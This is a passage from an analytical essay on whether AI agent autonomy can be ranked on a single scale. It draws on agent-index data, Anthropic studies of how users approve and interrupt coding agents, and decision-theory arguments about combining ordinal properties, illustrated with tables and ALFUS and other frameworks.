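The table above shows that the properties are logically separate, but they could still be correlated. Height and weight are also logically separate, yet taller people tend to be heavier. To find out whether the properties are correlated in agents, we have to look at agents that people use.

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. They placed them on Feng and colleagues' five levels and found that most agents operate across a range of levels. Chat assistants were mostly at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 to 5. Agents that firms build on business platforms often ran at levels 3 to 5 once deployed. Staufer and colleagues describe one product of each type in detail:

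| Product | Level | Where it acts | What needs approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | 2 to 4 | Outside websites, through a virtual browser | Sensitive steps such as paying |
| Perplexity Comet | 4 to 5 | Outside websites, through the user's browser | Nothing once it has started |
| HubSpot Breeze, when deployed | 5 | Mainly a firm's internal databases and tools | Actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run without approval |

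Breeze has a higher autonomy level than ChatGPT Agent, but it works mainly inside one firm's systems, while ChatGPT Agent acts on the open web. Staufer and colleagues say this confinement creates a natural sandbox, which limits effects outside the firm. Comet has both a high autonomy level and access to the web. The levels of these three products therefore do not indicate how widely each can act.

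A defender of levels might answer that Breeze's action scope is different from ChatGPT Agent's rather than narrower, since Breeze can corrupt customer records that ChatGPT Agent never touches. That may be right. But if we can't say which of the two has the wider scope, then even action scope has no single order, and a rank that is meant to include it is even harder to justify.

Agents at the top of the scale also differ in their safeguards in case of failure. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents, but found none for four agents that run autonomously, including Breeze.

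The Index can't show how closely the properties are correlated in agents generally, because of how it selected its 30 agents. To qualify, an agent had to reach at least level 2, pursue complex goals, change its environment through tools and handle a variety of loosely specified tasks. The invoice checker would fail the last requirement. The Index therefore excludes the critics' best evidence, agents like this one that are high on one property and low on another. It also excludes simple systems that are low on everything, and including them would have made the properties look more closely correlated. We can't tell which omission matters more. Staufer and colleagues also worked from documents and product demos and didn't test how the agents behave.

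### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides better evidence on what people allow agents to do. It analysed millions of interactions, some with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and the rest through the company's public API, which other firms use to build on its models. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings.

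Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

Experienced users give the agent more autonomy if autonomy is measured by approvals, but less if it is measured by interruptions. Anthropic explains this as a change of strategy. People who approve every action can refuse a bad one before it happens, so they seldom need to interrupt, while people who let the agent run watch it and step in when something goes wrong.

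This is good evidence that two kinds of user involvement can move in opposite directions, but the figures compare groups of users rather than sessions, so they don't show that a user interrupts more in the same sessions in which the agent needs no approval. Total involvement may also have fallen, because one interruption can replace dozens of approvals. The figures also reflect an old default. In August 2026, new sessions on several subscription plans began using an automated check on each action instead of asking the user, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

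Other figures suggest that some of the properties do rise together. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. The agent took about eight actions per turn when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when the agent made over 80% of the planning decisions.

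So agents that decide more of the plan also do more between messages from the user, as we would expect if a single scale captured autonomy. We can't tell from the study whether agents that do more between messages have more freedom over goals or over methods, because it counts both what to do and which approach to take as planning decisions. It also covers only one product, which people use mostly for software.

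Whether human involvement rises or falls as tasks get harder can depend on what counts as involvement. In the API data, some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of tool calls (single uses of a tool) on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* reports more contact on complex tasks in Claude Code, where users interrupt only slightly more than on simple tasks but the agent checks in with them about twice as often. The two datasets come from different products, which may explain part of the contrast.

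Anthropic also had Claude, its own model, score 998,481 tool calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A low autonomy score meant the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions. Anthropic then grouped similar actions and plotted each group's average scores. Only a few groups scored high on both. The plot is of limited use for the third premise, because risk is not one of the five properties and averaging hides the differences within a group.

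### How strong a correlation would have to be

Suppose that permissions and duration were strongly correlated across all agents. A rank based on permissions would then tell us something about duration, but it would still put some pairs of agents in the wrong order. If the two properties follow a bivariate normal distribution (the two-variable form of the bell curve) with correlation r, the chance that two randomly chosen agents come in opposite orders on the two properties is

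1/2 − arcsin(r)/π.

| Correlation r | Pairs in opposite orders |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 10% |
| 1 | 0% |

Most social scientists would call 0.8 a strong correlation, but two properties correlated at that level would still order one in five pairs of agents differently. The table is only a guide, because real properties of agents won't follow this distribution exactly and some of them aren't numerical. With five properties instead of two, there would be more pairs that at least two properties order differently.

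Whether one pair in five is too many depends on what the scale is used for. A researcher studying whether agents in general are becoming more autonomous can tolerate it, because errors about individual agents tend to cancel out in a large sample. A hospital choosing between two agents can't rely on errors canceling out.

The correlation would also have to hold once people began to rely on the rank. If insurers charged more for agents at level 5, a firm could add an approval button to move its agent down to level 4 without changing the agent's credentials. If many firms did this, the level would become a less reliable indicator of reach.

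The third premise would therefore not rule out a single scale if the properties were very closely correlated in the agents the scale covers and stayed so under this kind of pressure. To check, researchers would need values for all five properties on the same agents, which neither the Index nor Anthropic's studies provide. The data show only that some widely used agents are high on one property without being high on another.

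### What philosophers divide when they divide autonomy

The fourth premise concerns what "autonomy" means, and philosophers writing about people have often concluded that it covers several things. In *Three Dimensions of Autonomy* (2014), Catriona Mackenzie distinguishes self-determination, self-governance and self-authorisation. Roughly, people need the freedom and opportunity to act on their choices, the skills to make choices that fit their values, and a sense that they are entitled to decide. Suzy Killmister's *Taking the Measure of Autonomy* (2018) distinguishes four dimensions: self-definition, self-realisation, self-unification and self-constitution.

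Part of this reasoning applies to software. A political prisoner may know exactly how she wants to live and have no opportunity to do it, so someone can have the inner abilities that autonomy requires without the outside freedom to use them. A highly capable agent with no permissions is in a somewhat similar position. But the invoice checker has no view of its own entitlement to decide, and no commitments to keep or break. Mackenzie and Killmister also ask what people need to govern their own lives, whereas someone who rates an agent wants to know how closely to supervise it. Their accounts show that a concept of autonomy can have several dimensions, but not that the five properties are dimensions of a single concept.

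Margaret Boden wrote her account of autonomy with machines in mind. Michael Wheeler's chapter on autonomy in the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* presents her account as three aspects of control: how far a system's own experience has shaped its behaviour, how far the mechanisms behind that behaviour arise within the system instead of coming from a designer, and how far the system can reflect on those mechanisms and change them. Wheeler treats these aspects as the axes of an "autonomy space", in which higher values mean more autonomy.

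The invoice checker would be near zero on all three axes, though Feng and colleagues' scale puts it at the top. Wheeler can accept both ratings because he distinguishes a demanding sense of autonomy from a milder one. In the demanding sense, an autonomous system forms its own plan for its life and revises it in light of experience. He thinks Boden's axes don't fully capture this sense. The milder sense only requires that people have ceded significant control to the system within some domain, as they do with self-driving cars.

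This suggests an awkward objection to the fourth premise. People may use "autonomy" for different things, just as they use "bank" for both a financial institution and the side of a river. Nobody infers from the two meanings of "bank" that banks have two dimensions, and the remedy for "autonomy" may simply be to pick one meaning and stick to it.

### Autonomy as operation without user involvement

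Feng and colleagues measure autonomy only by user involvement, and treat what an agent's tools can reach, how well it performs and where it operates as separate facts about it. The 2007 revision of ALFUS, a US framework for unmanned vehicles, similarly measured autonomy by independence from humans and treated the difficulty of the mission and the surroundings as context. Hugging Face's *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* likewise lists autonomy as one of several interrelated dimensions on which agents vary.

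The best reply to critics of a single scale is to use "autonomy" for one property and measure the others separately. This has precedents in science. How cold a winter day feels depends on temperature, wind and humidity. Physicists used the word "temperature" for one of these and measured the other two separately, rather than concluding that temperature has three dimensions. A forecaster can still report all three.

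The narrow definition also describes the critics' favourite examples clearly and without contradiction. The database assistant has low autonomy and wide access, and the invoice checker has high autonomy and narrow access. If access were part of autonomy, a risk assessor who considered both would count access twice.

Critics can object that ordinary speakers mean more than this by "autonomy". A newspaper reader who learns that an agent is "highly autonomous" may well imagine that it sets its own goals and has broad access. But that is a reason to explain the term, as with many technical terms. If the narrow definition picks out a single property, the fourth premise is false and the argument does not rule out a single scale.

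Defining autonomy by user involvement may not reduce it to a single property. Feng and colleagues themselves call involvement "multifaceted" and say that it ranges from direct control to light supervision. Of the five properties, only action scope clearly falls outside their definition. The other four describe different ways of being involved: permissions determine which actions a user must approve, duration determines how often someone must check on the agent, goal-setting latitude concerns whether the user chooses the aim, and fallback responsibility concerns whether anybody has to step in after a failure.

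### Two ways to spend twenty minutes

Two new versions of the purchasing agent each take up 20 minutes of the office manager's time a week. The weekly planner shows the manager on Monday what it intends to buy. The manager spends the 20 minutes reviewing the plan and asking for changes, and the agent then places the week's orders without asking anyone. The order-by-order agent decides what the office needs and compares suppliers on its own, but it asks the manager to approve each of its 40 weekly orders, which takes 30 seconds per order.

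| How we measure involvement | More autonomous agent |
|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues' levels | The order-by-order agent, at level 4 |
| Number of times the manager must answer | The weekly planner, with one against 40 |
| Longest time without an answer | The weekly planner, with most of a week |
| Minutes of the manager's attention | Neither |

Feng and colleagues' descriptions put the weekly planner at about level 3, because it seeks feedback on its plan, and the order-by-order agent at level 4, because it asks only for approvals. This ranking is reasonable if having a say in the plan counts for more than approving purchases, but that judgement doesn't follow from the definition.

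The two managers can also catch different mistakes. If the agent tries to order 400 chairs instead of 40 on Wednesday, the order-by-order agent's manager has a chance to notice before the money is spent, but the weekly planner's manager doesn't. If the agent sets out to replace all the office furniture, the weekly planner's manager can see that on Monday, while the other manager sees 40 separate requests that may each look sensible.

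Existing products let users approve either single actions or whole plans. In some of Anthropic's apps, users can set each type of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so an agent might read a calendar freely but have to ask before sending an invitation. In Claude Code, users can review and approve a whole plan. In its announcement of auto mode, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of requests to approve a single action. Most single requests are probably for routine commands, so the gap doesn't prove that people read them carelessly. Still, approving a plan is not equivalent to approving a command, so we can't add the two together as equal units.

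A defender of the single scale could narrow the definition again, so that autonomy means only the longest time an agent may run before a person has to answer. That is one property, and it would place the weekly planner above the order-by-order agent without weighing plans against purchases. The critics' argument does not apply to such a scale. But its levels would show only how long an agent may run, and a buyer would learn more from the number of hours.

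## When several ordered properties can be reduced to one number

The critics' argument does not apply to a level that records only how long an agent may run, but such a level leaves out the other four properties. A level that covers all five has to combine them, and mathematics can help determine when that is possible. The illustrative scores below run from 0 to 3. A higher score always means more autonomy, so a 3 for fallback means no person is ready to recover from a failure.

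| Agent | Scope | Permissions | Duration | Goals | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice checker | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Database assistant | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Research agent | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Purchasing agent | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unattended purchasing agent | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

An autonomy profile is a row of this table, with one value per property. One profile dominates another if it is at least as high on every property and higher on at least one. The unattended purchasing agent dominates the purchasing agent because it scores higher on duration and fallback and the same on everything else. It also dominates the invoice checker, which has less scope and fewer permissions.

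No other agent in the table dominates another. For example, the unattended purchasing agent scores higher than the research agent on four properties but lower on goals. Two profiles are incomparable if they differ and neither dominates the other. Eight of the ten pairs here are incomparable.

Dominance requires no weights or step sizes, only a judgement of which agent is higher on each property, so a ranking based on the five properties should at least respect it. Five agents can be ranked without ties in 5! = 120 ways. The unattended purchasing agent comes above both the purchasing agent and the invoice checker in 40 of these, because each of the three ranks highest among them equally often. The database assistant comes first in eight of those 40 rankings and last in another eight.

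Everyday choices have the same structure. Bouyssou and Pirlot's *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM* describes a consultant who compares five offices by commute, client access, services, size and cost. Dominance orders only one of the ten pairs of offices, so the consultant chooses by stating trade-offs, for example that 8% more clients nearby would make up for a commute five minutes longer. Another tenant could make different trade-offs and choose a different office without being wrong about any of the offices. Similarly, two buyers could agree on every score in the table above and still rank the agents differently.

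Bouyssou, Marchant and colleagues point out in *Evaluation and Decision Models* that nearly equivalent options belong close together in a ranking, whereas incomparable ones may belong far apart. If a scale gives the invoice checker and the purchasing agent the same level because neither dominates the other, readers will probably assume that the two are alike.

### How often two agents can be ranked by dominance

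Suppose that agents vary on k independent properties, each measured finely enough that ties never happen. For two randomly chosen agents, a and b, the chance that a is higher on any one property is 1/2. The chance that a is higher on all k is (1/2)^k, and b has the same chance. The probability that one dominates the other is therefore

2 × (1/2)^k = 2^(1−k).

If each property ranks the items independently and at random, the probability that one of two items ranks above the other on every property is 1/2 for two properties, 1/4 for three and 1/16 for five. *Linear Extensions and Comparable Pairs in Partial Orders* (2016) describes this model as a random k-dimensional partial order, in which one item is above another only if it ranks higher in all k random rankings.

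Rough scores make more pairs of agents comparable. If each of the four scores is equally likely, the first agent scores at least as high as the second on a given property with probability 5/8, and on all five with probability (5/8)^5, or about 9.5%. Counting both directions and leaving out identical profiles gives about 19%, compared with 6% for fine measurements. Some of the extra pairs are comparable only because rough scores don't record small differences, so the agents look easier to rank than they are.

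Correlation also raises the chance. The table below extends the earlier calculation from two normally distributed properties to five, assuming that every pair has the same correlation.

| Correlation | Pairs ordered by dominance, five properties |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 58% |
| 0.95 | 79% |
| 1 | 100% |

To derive the 33% figure, we can write the difference between two agents on each property as a shared part plus a separate part. At a correlation of 0.5, all these parts are independent draws from the same bell curve. All five differences are positive when the negative of the shared part is smaller than every separate part. It is then the smallest of six independent draws, which has a probability of 1/6. All five differences are negative with the same probability, so the total is 1/3.

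With five properties, even if any two had a correlation of 0.95, dominance would leave about one pair of agents in five unranked, twice as many as with only two properties. A strong correlation between two properties is therefore much weaker evidence for a single scale when there are three others.

Properties can also trade off against each other. *On multivariate quantiles under partial orders* (2009) gives an extreme case, in which every point lies on a simplex, a surface where the coordinates always add up to the same total, so no two points are comparable. A firm would produce this pattern if it required each agent's scores on the five properties to add up to six, because an agent could then gain a point on one property only by losing one on another. Safin and Balta advise giving less agency to agents that work with less human involvement. Firms that followed this advice would move closer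 to this pattern, and their agents might be safer but harder to rank.

### Adding the scores

The simplest way to rank all ten pairs is to add up the scores. The invoice checker and the purchasing agent then tie at 6. But the scores are only ordinal, so any numerical labels that keep the four steps in order describe the same facts. The next table shows the totals for the same profiles under four sets of labels.

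| Labels for the four steps | Invoice checker | Database assistant | Research agent | Purchasing agent | Unattended purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| 0, 1, 2, 4 | 8 | 4 | 9 | 6 | 12 |
| 0, 2, 3, 4 | 8 | 4 | 13 | 10 | 14 |
| 0, 5, 6, 7 | 14 | 7 | 28 | 22 | 26 |

The second set puts the invoice checker ahead of the purchasing agent by 8 to 6, because it makes the top step larger and the invoice checker has two top scores. The third set makes the first step larger, which puts the purchasing agent ahead by 10 to 8. In the fourth, the research agent overtakes the unattended purchasing agent. None of the agents has changed, and the original scores give no reason to prefer one set of labels to another.

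Averages have the same problem as totals, because dividing each total by five doesn't change their order. Marichal and Mesiar (2009), in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*, say that comparing averages on an ordinal scale is meaningless. Bouyssou and colleagues describe a student choosing a used car who converts magazine verdicts, from "serious deficiency" to "exceptional", into the numbers 0 to 4 and averages them. They call this arbitrary because it assumes that the steps between verdicts are equally large and that every aspect of the car's braking matters equally. Weighted averages, such as those used in ALFUS, also require steps of a known size.

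Multiplying the scores doesn't avoid the problem either. As Bouyssou and Pirlot note, a product of positive numbers gives the same order as a sum of their logarithms, so multiplying the scores is equivalent to choosing different labels and adding them. With the labels 1 to 4, the product is 16 for the invoice checker and 36 for the purchasing agent. With the labels 0 to 3, every agent except the research agent gets zero.

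Some pairs of agents keep the same order whichever labels are chosen, as long as all five properties use the same labels. Sorted from highest to lowest, the research agent's scores are 3, 2, 1, 1, 1 and the purchasing agent's are 2, 2, 1, 1, 0. The research agent's score is at least as high at every position and higher at two, so its total is higher under any shared set of labels. Six of the ten pairs keep the same order in this way.

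But we can't tell from the scores whether a 3 for scope represents as much autonomy as a 3 for duration. If each property can have its own labels, either agent in any of the eight incomparable pairs can get the higher total. For example, the database assistant gets the highest total if the top label for scope is changed to 20 and the other labels stay the same. Only the two pairs ordered by dominance keep the same order whatever labels we choose.

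### When one number loses nothing

A single rank loses no information if the profiles it covers can be ordered so that each is at least as high as the one below it on every property and higher on at least one. Social scientists call this cumulative pattern a Guttman scale, after the sociologist Louis Guttman. A company whose standard packages are each more autonomous in every respect than the last would have such a scale.

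Suppose we ask five yes-or-no questions about each agent, such as whether it can change records and whether it runs overnight. The answers can form 2^5 = 32 patterns. If the questions form a Guttman scale, a yes to one question implies a yes to all the questions before it, so only six patterns occur, from no yeses to five. If an agent has three yeses, they must be for the first three questions.

Scoring each property from 0 to 3 allows longer chains. Five properties have 4^5 = 1,024 possible profiles, but going from all zeros to all threes takes at most 15 steps, so a chain can contain at most 16 profiles. A five-level scale can identify only five profiles exactly.

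A profile can always be stored in one number by writing its scores as digits. The unattended purchasing agent's profile becomes 22303, and anyone can read the five scores back. But the database assistant's profile becomes 30000, which ranks higher because the first digit, scope, outweighs all the others. Anyone who ranks agents by this number is treating the smallest difference in scope as more important than all the other differences combined.

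To test whether real agents follow a cumulative pattern, researchers can use the coefficient of reproducibility. They put the questions in an order, match each agent to the cumulative pattern that requires the fewest changed answers, and count the changes as errors. The coefficient is

1 − (number of errors) / (number of answers).

For the five example agents, let a score of 2 or 3 count as yes:

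| Agent | Duration | Fallback | Scope | Permissions | Goals | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice checker | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | 0 |
| Database assistant | No | No | Yes | No | No | 1 |
| Research agent | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | 1 |
| Purchasing agent | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| Unattended purchasing agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 0 |

There are four errors in 25 answers, so the coefficient is 0.84, and no other order of the questions gives a higher value. Researchers commonly ask for at least 0.9. The database assistant contributes only one error, but correcting it would mean recording that the assistant lacks wide access, and its wide access is what a hospital most needs to know about.

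Even a coefficient of 0.9 allows 50 errors for 100 agents and five questions, so half of the agents could each have one wrong answer. The coefficient can also be high without any cumulative pattern. If only 5% of agents get a yes on each question, always guessing no is right 95% of the time. Researchers should therefore check how much the pattern improves on guessing the most common answer to each question. For the five example agents, that guess produces nine errors.

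### When a weighted sum is justified

Most sets of agents probably won't form a chain, but a sum may still order them properly if something other than arbitrary labels determines the size of the steps. In decision theory, the usual model is an additive value function:

V = v₁(scope) + v₂(permissions) + v₃(duration) + v₄(goals) + v₅(fallback).

Each v converts a property's value into a number that already includes its weight. The sum has to match somebody's judgements about which agents are more autonomous. Those judgements must be transitive, and they must be complete, meaning that the person can compare any two agents. They must also satisfy preferential independence, meaning that trade-offs among some of the properties don't depend on the values of the others. *Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence* calls this one of the most widely used conditions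 for building multiattribute utility functions.

In *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960), the economist Gerard Debreu proved that these conditions are enough if at least three properties matter and some technical requirements hold, for example that the judgements don't jump when a value changes slightly. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook helped make preferential independence a standard part of decision analysis.

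The assessor's trade-offs then determine the size of the steps. Suppose an assessor takes the increase in a purchasing agent's spending limit from 100 to 500 dollars as one unit of autonomy:

1. The assessor considers an agent with a 500-dollar limit that reports every hour, and decides that an agent with a 100-dollar limit would be equally autonomous if it reported every four hours. Going from one hour to four is therefore worth one unit.
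2. The assessor then considers an agent with a 500-dollar limit that reports every four hours, and decides that an agent with a 100-dollar limit would match it by reporting every 12 hours. Going from four hours to 12 is worth one more unit.

One, four and twelve hours now have the values 0, 1 and 2. Changing these to 0, 1 and 4 would contradict the assessor's answers. Bouyssou and Pirlot compare the method to measuring a rod by laying copies of a standard rod end to end.

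The method fails if the answers depend on a third property. An assessor might take autonomy to mean how much an agent can do before a person can stop it, and compare two purchasing agents that each place one order a minute. The broad agent may order anything in the catalogue and reports hourly, while the narrow agent may order only paper and toner and reports weekly.

If a monitoring program alerts a buyer who can stop either agent within five minutes, each can place about five orders. The assessor judges the broad agent more autonomous, because its orders could be for anything. Without the program and the buyer, the broad agent can place 60 orders before somebody reads its report, and the narrow agent can place 10,080. The assessor now judges the narrow agent more autonomous. Write p for the value of permissions, d for duration and f for fallback. The two judgements require

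p(broad) + d(hour) + f(buyer) > p(narrow) + d(week) + f(buyer)

and

p(broad) + d(hour) + f(nobody) < p(narrow) + d(week) + f(nobody).

The fallback term is the same on both sides of each line, so it cancels. That leaves p(broad) + d(hour) both greater and less than p(narrow) + d(week), which is impossible. No choice of weights or labels can reproduce this assessor's judgements, though each judgement is reasonable. Expected losses raise a similar difficulty because they involve multiplying probabilities by amounts.

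A defender of indices can reply that the properties were badly chosen. Bouyssou and Pirlot discuss the same reply using the example of a meal. Most gourmets prefer red wine with beef and white wine with fish, so their preference between wines depends on the main course. Many decision analysts hold that such dependence is almost always due to poorly structured attributes. Here we could replace duration and fallback with a single property, the time before a person can stop the agent. For the broad agent, this would be five minutes with the buyer and about an hour without, and the assessor's two judgements would no longer conflict.

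This is a good reply, and it makes a sensible index easier to build. It also means somebody has to find the interactions first, and the firm should keep the original values, because the combined figure doesn't show whether a short delay comes from frequent reports or a reliable buyer.

Action scope and permissions also interact, since permissions are part of the scope. If the two are scored so that permissions can't exceed scope, only 10 of the 16 combinations of scores are possible. The method above requires comparing a wide range of combinations, so it can fail where the assessor would have to judge an agent that couldn't exist.

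Even when adding the scores is justified, the total only ranks the agents unless the assessor also compares the sizes of the differences between them. Taking the exponential of every total would preserve the ranking but change the gaps. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) criticizes some papers for justifying additive functions by preferential independence without mentioning the further assumptions about strength of preference. An index that scores three agents 4, 6 and 8 may therefore rank them correctly without showing that the two gaps in autonomy are equal.

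### Taking the highest score

A more cautious rule is to rate each agent by its highest score on any property. This doesn't require knowing how far apart the levels are. If all five properties share the same labels, changing those labels in the same way for every property doesn't affect how the agents are ranked, as long as the levels stay in order. The same is true of using the middle or lowest score.

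| Rule | Invoice checker | Database assistant | Research agent | Purchasing agent | Unattended purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Middle score | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a rule treats the properties alike, never gives a lower result when a score rises, and returns the shared score when all the scores are equal. Suppose also that its results stay valid when all the scores are relabelled in the same order-preserving way. Marichal and Mesiar show that, on a continuous scale, such a rule must always pick the score at a fixed place in the sorted list, such as the first or the middle.

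The highest score is the most useful of these for somebody worried about overlooking a dangerous property. The database assistant has the lowest total under all four sets of labels above, but its highest score is 3 because of its credentials. A highest score of 1 also means that none of an agent's five scores is above 1, whereas a total of 5 could mean five ones or a three and a two.

A high result is much less informative because it doesn't show which properties produced it. Four of the five example agents get a 3: the database assistant for scope, the research agent for goals, and the invoice checker and unattended purchasing agent for both duration and fallback. The last two tie even though the purchasing agent dominates the invoice checker. If a firm cut the purchasing agent's access, the agent's rating would stay at 3 as long as nobody was on call.

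Assessors can break most ties by comparing the second-highest scores, then the third-highest, and so on. This puts the unattended purchasing agent first, followed by the invoice checker, the research agent, the database assistant and the purchasing agent. The order respects dominance and stays the same under any common relabelling, but one 3 outweighs any number of 2s.

The rule also requires scores on different properties to be comparable. If we relabel the steps for scope alone as 0, 1, 4 and 5, the purchasing agent's highest score becomes 4 and it overtakes the research agent, whose highest score is still 3. Marichal and Mesiar find that when every property has its own independent ordinal scale, the only continuous rules left either give every agent the same result or depend on only one property. They call the second kind a "dictatorial aggregation".

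A firm can make the scores comparable by giving them a common meaning. It might decide that a 3 on any property means a director must approve the agent, and a 2 means a department head must. The firm can then use the highest score to determine who must approve the agent, regardless of which property received it. But the firm has to set these thresholds separately for each property, and another firm could reasonably set them differently.

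Counting the properties on which each agent is higher would avoid the need for a common scale, but a tie under this rule cannot mean equal autonomy. The research agent beats the invoice checker by three properties to two, while the purchasing agent ties with both, two to two. If ties meant equality, the research agent and the invoice checker would also have to be equal. Bouyssou and colleagues find a worse problem when they apply a weighted version of this rule to 14 cars. One car counts as at least as good as another if criteria with 60% of the total weight support that judgment. All but one of the cars then belong to cycles, in which each car is at least as good as the next and the last is at least as good as the first.

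## Profiles and indices that have been proposed

A firm without a good rule for merging the five properties can still record them separately. Several groups have designed similar schemes, though none gives each of the five properties its own value. Some schemes produce only a profile, while others also compute a number from it.

### ALFUS and the washing machine

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology began work on ALFUS (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems) in 2003. Government laboratories, military users and contractors wanted a common way to specify and measure the autonomy of drones, ground robots and other unmanned vehicles. After 17 workshops, Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, set out three axes:

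- Mission complexity covers how many layers of subtasks a mission has, how much the vehicle must cooperate with others, and how much it plans along the way.
- Environmental complexity covers terrain, weather, obstacles and radio interference, as well as how few of the vehicle's possible moves are correct ones.
- Human independence covers how much of the mission time people spend intervening, how much of the plan they write in advance, and whether they assign whole missions or steer.

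A washing machine shows why the group wanted three axes. It needs no human help during a wash cycle, but Huang and colleagues deny that this alone gives it a high autonomy level. At the first workshop, the group used "level of autonomy" to cover all three axes, but later they used it for human independence only and called the combination "contextual autonomous capability". By the later definition, the washing machine does have a high level of autonomy during a cycle, but low scores for mission and environment. The invoice checker would have much the same profile.

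To score a vehicle, an assessor divides its mission into tasks and subtasks, scores the smallest subtasks on each metric, and averages the scores upwards. In one example, a reconnaissance vehicle has to move to a position at a safe distance. This subtask scores 6 on a metric with a weight of 1 and 8 on a metric with a weight of 1.2, so its combined score is

(6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8.

This formula divides by the number of metrics instead of the sum of the weights. Dividing by that sum, 2.2, would give about 7.1. With the published formula, a subtask that scored 10 on both metrics would get 11, although ALFUS levels stop at 10. Huang and colleagues leave open whether the weights should add up to a fixed total, and they recommend using only 0 and 1 until somebody writes guidelines.

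They also recognise that an average can hide a weakness. A vehicle that perceives its surroundings badly can't carry out complex manoeuvres, however good its other scores are, so they would use the lower score in such cases. To do this, an assessor has to know which abilities depend on which others.

Huang and colleagues say that the three axis scores could be averaged into a single index, but that it would probably be "over-simplified". In an appendix, they still sketch an index that converts each axis to a score from 0 to 3 and adds the scores, on the hypothesis that every step counts equally. Ten profiles add up to 6. One describes a remotely controlled vehicle on a hard mission in a hard environment (3, 3, 0). Another describes a vehicle on an equally hard mission in a simple, unchanging environment, with a person who sets only strategic goals (3, 0, 3). A commander who knew only that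 both vehicles scored 6 couldn't tell which one needed a driver.

The axes also overlap. Every mission takes place in some environment, so fog can make both the environment and the mission more complex, and a total score would count the fog twice. The working group considered merging these two axes but kept them separate. It did not settle whether a mission becomes less complex when people do part of it.

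Even environmental complexity has no obvious order. A wide ditch may stop a small vehicle but not a large one, while a narrow bridge may stop only the large one. Huang and colleagues suggest that comparisons may make sense only within a stated context. They note that an ant and a robot could both have the top score for independence but little else in common.

Giving a vehicle an overall ALFUS score might also require someone to break down every mission in every environment, which the group expected to take enormous effort. In 2007 some metrics still had no scale, and the group was not updating its scoring software. It published no figures on whether different assessors reach the same scores, though it warned that judgements of an operator's workload can be highly subjective.

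The group's definitions were adopted more widely than its scores. By 2007, two standards from the standards body ASTM International and a Department of Defense safety guide had drawn on ALFUS terminology. This suggests that engineers wanted a shared vocabulary, but not that they found the measurements useful. The Defense Science Board's later framework of design questions required no scoring, but it also provided no way to compare vehicles.

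### Four dimensions for AI agents

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe AI agents by autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Autonomy runs from A.0, for a system that acts only as its principal dictates, to A.5, for one that performs all tasks without oversight. Generality distinguishes narrow systems from general-purpose ones. Efficacy, the ability to perceive and change an environment, combines two judgements:

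| Environment | Agent only observes | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people who interpret its output or act on it.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profile four systems, including the Go-playing program AlphaGo and Waymo's driverless car. Under the efficacy table, a Go program that acts only on a simulated board can score at most E.3, even with complete control of the game. A driverless car must score at least E.3 because it acts in the physical world. An E.3 score alone therefore doesn't distinguish a program that can't harm anyone from a car that can run someone over.

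Efficacy is itself a small index. For agents that do more than observe, each value in the table is the rank of the impact (1, 2 or 3) plus the rank of the environment (0, 1 or 2). Going from a simulated to a mediated environment therefore counts as much as going from constrained to intermediate impact. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call such judgements heuristics and accept that the weightings may need adjusting and that speed, scale or reversibility could be added.

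The database assistant is hard to place in this table. It changes real records, so its environment isn't simulated, but it doesn't handle physical objects either. Its environment might count as mediated because a person decides on every command. In that case, dropping the approvals might raise the assistant's efficacy along with its autonomy, though its tools and credentials would be the same. An example in the paper has the same ambiguity. The paper presents the difference between a financial adviser that can only recommend trades and one that executes them as a difference in efficacy, but the two also differ in what they may do alone.

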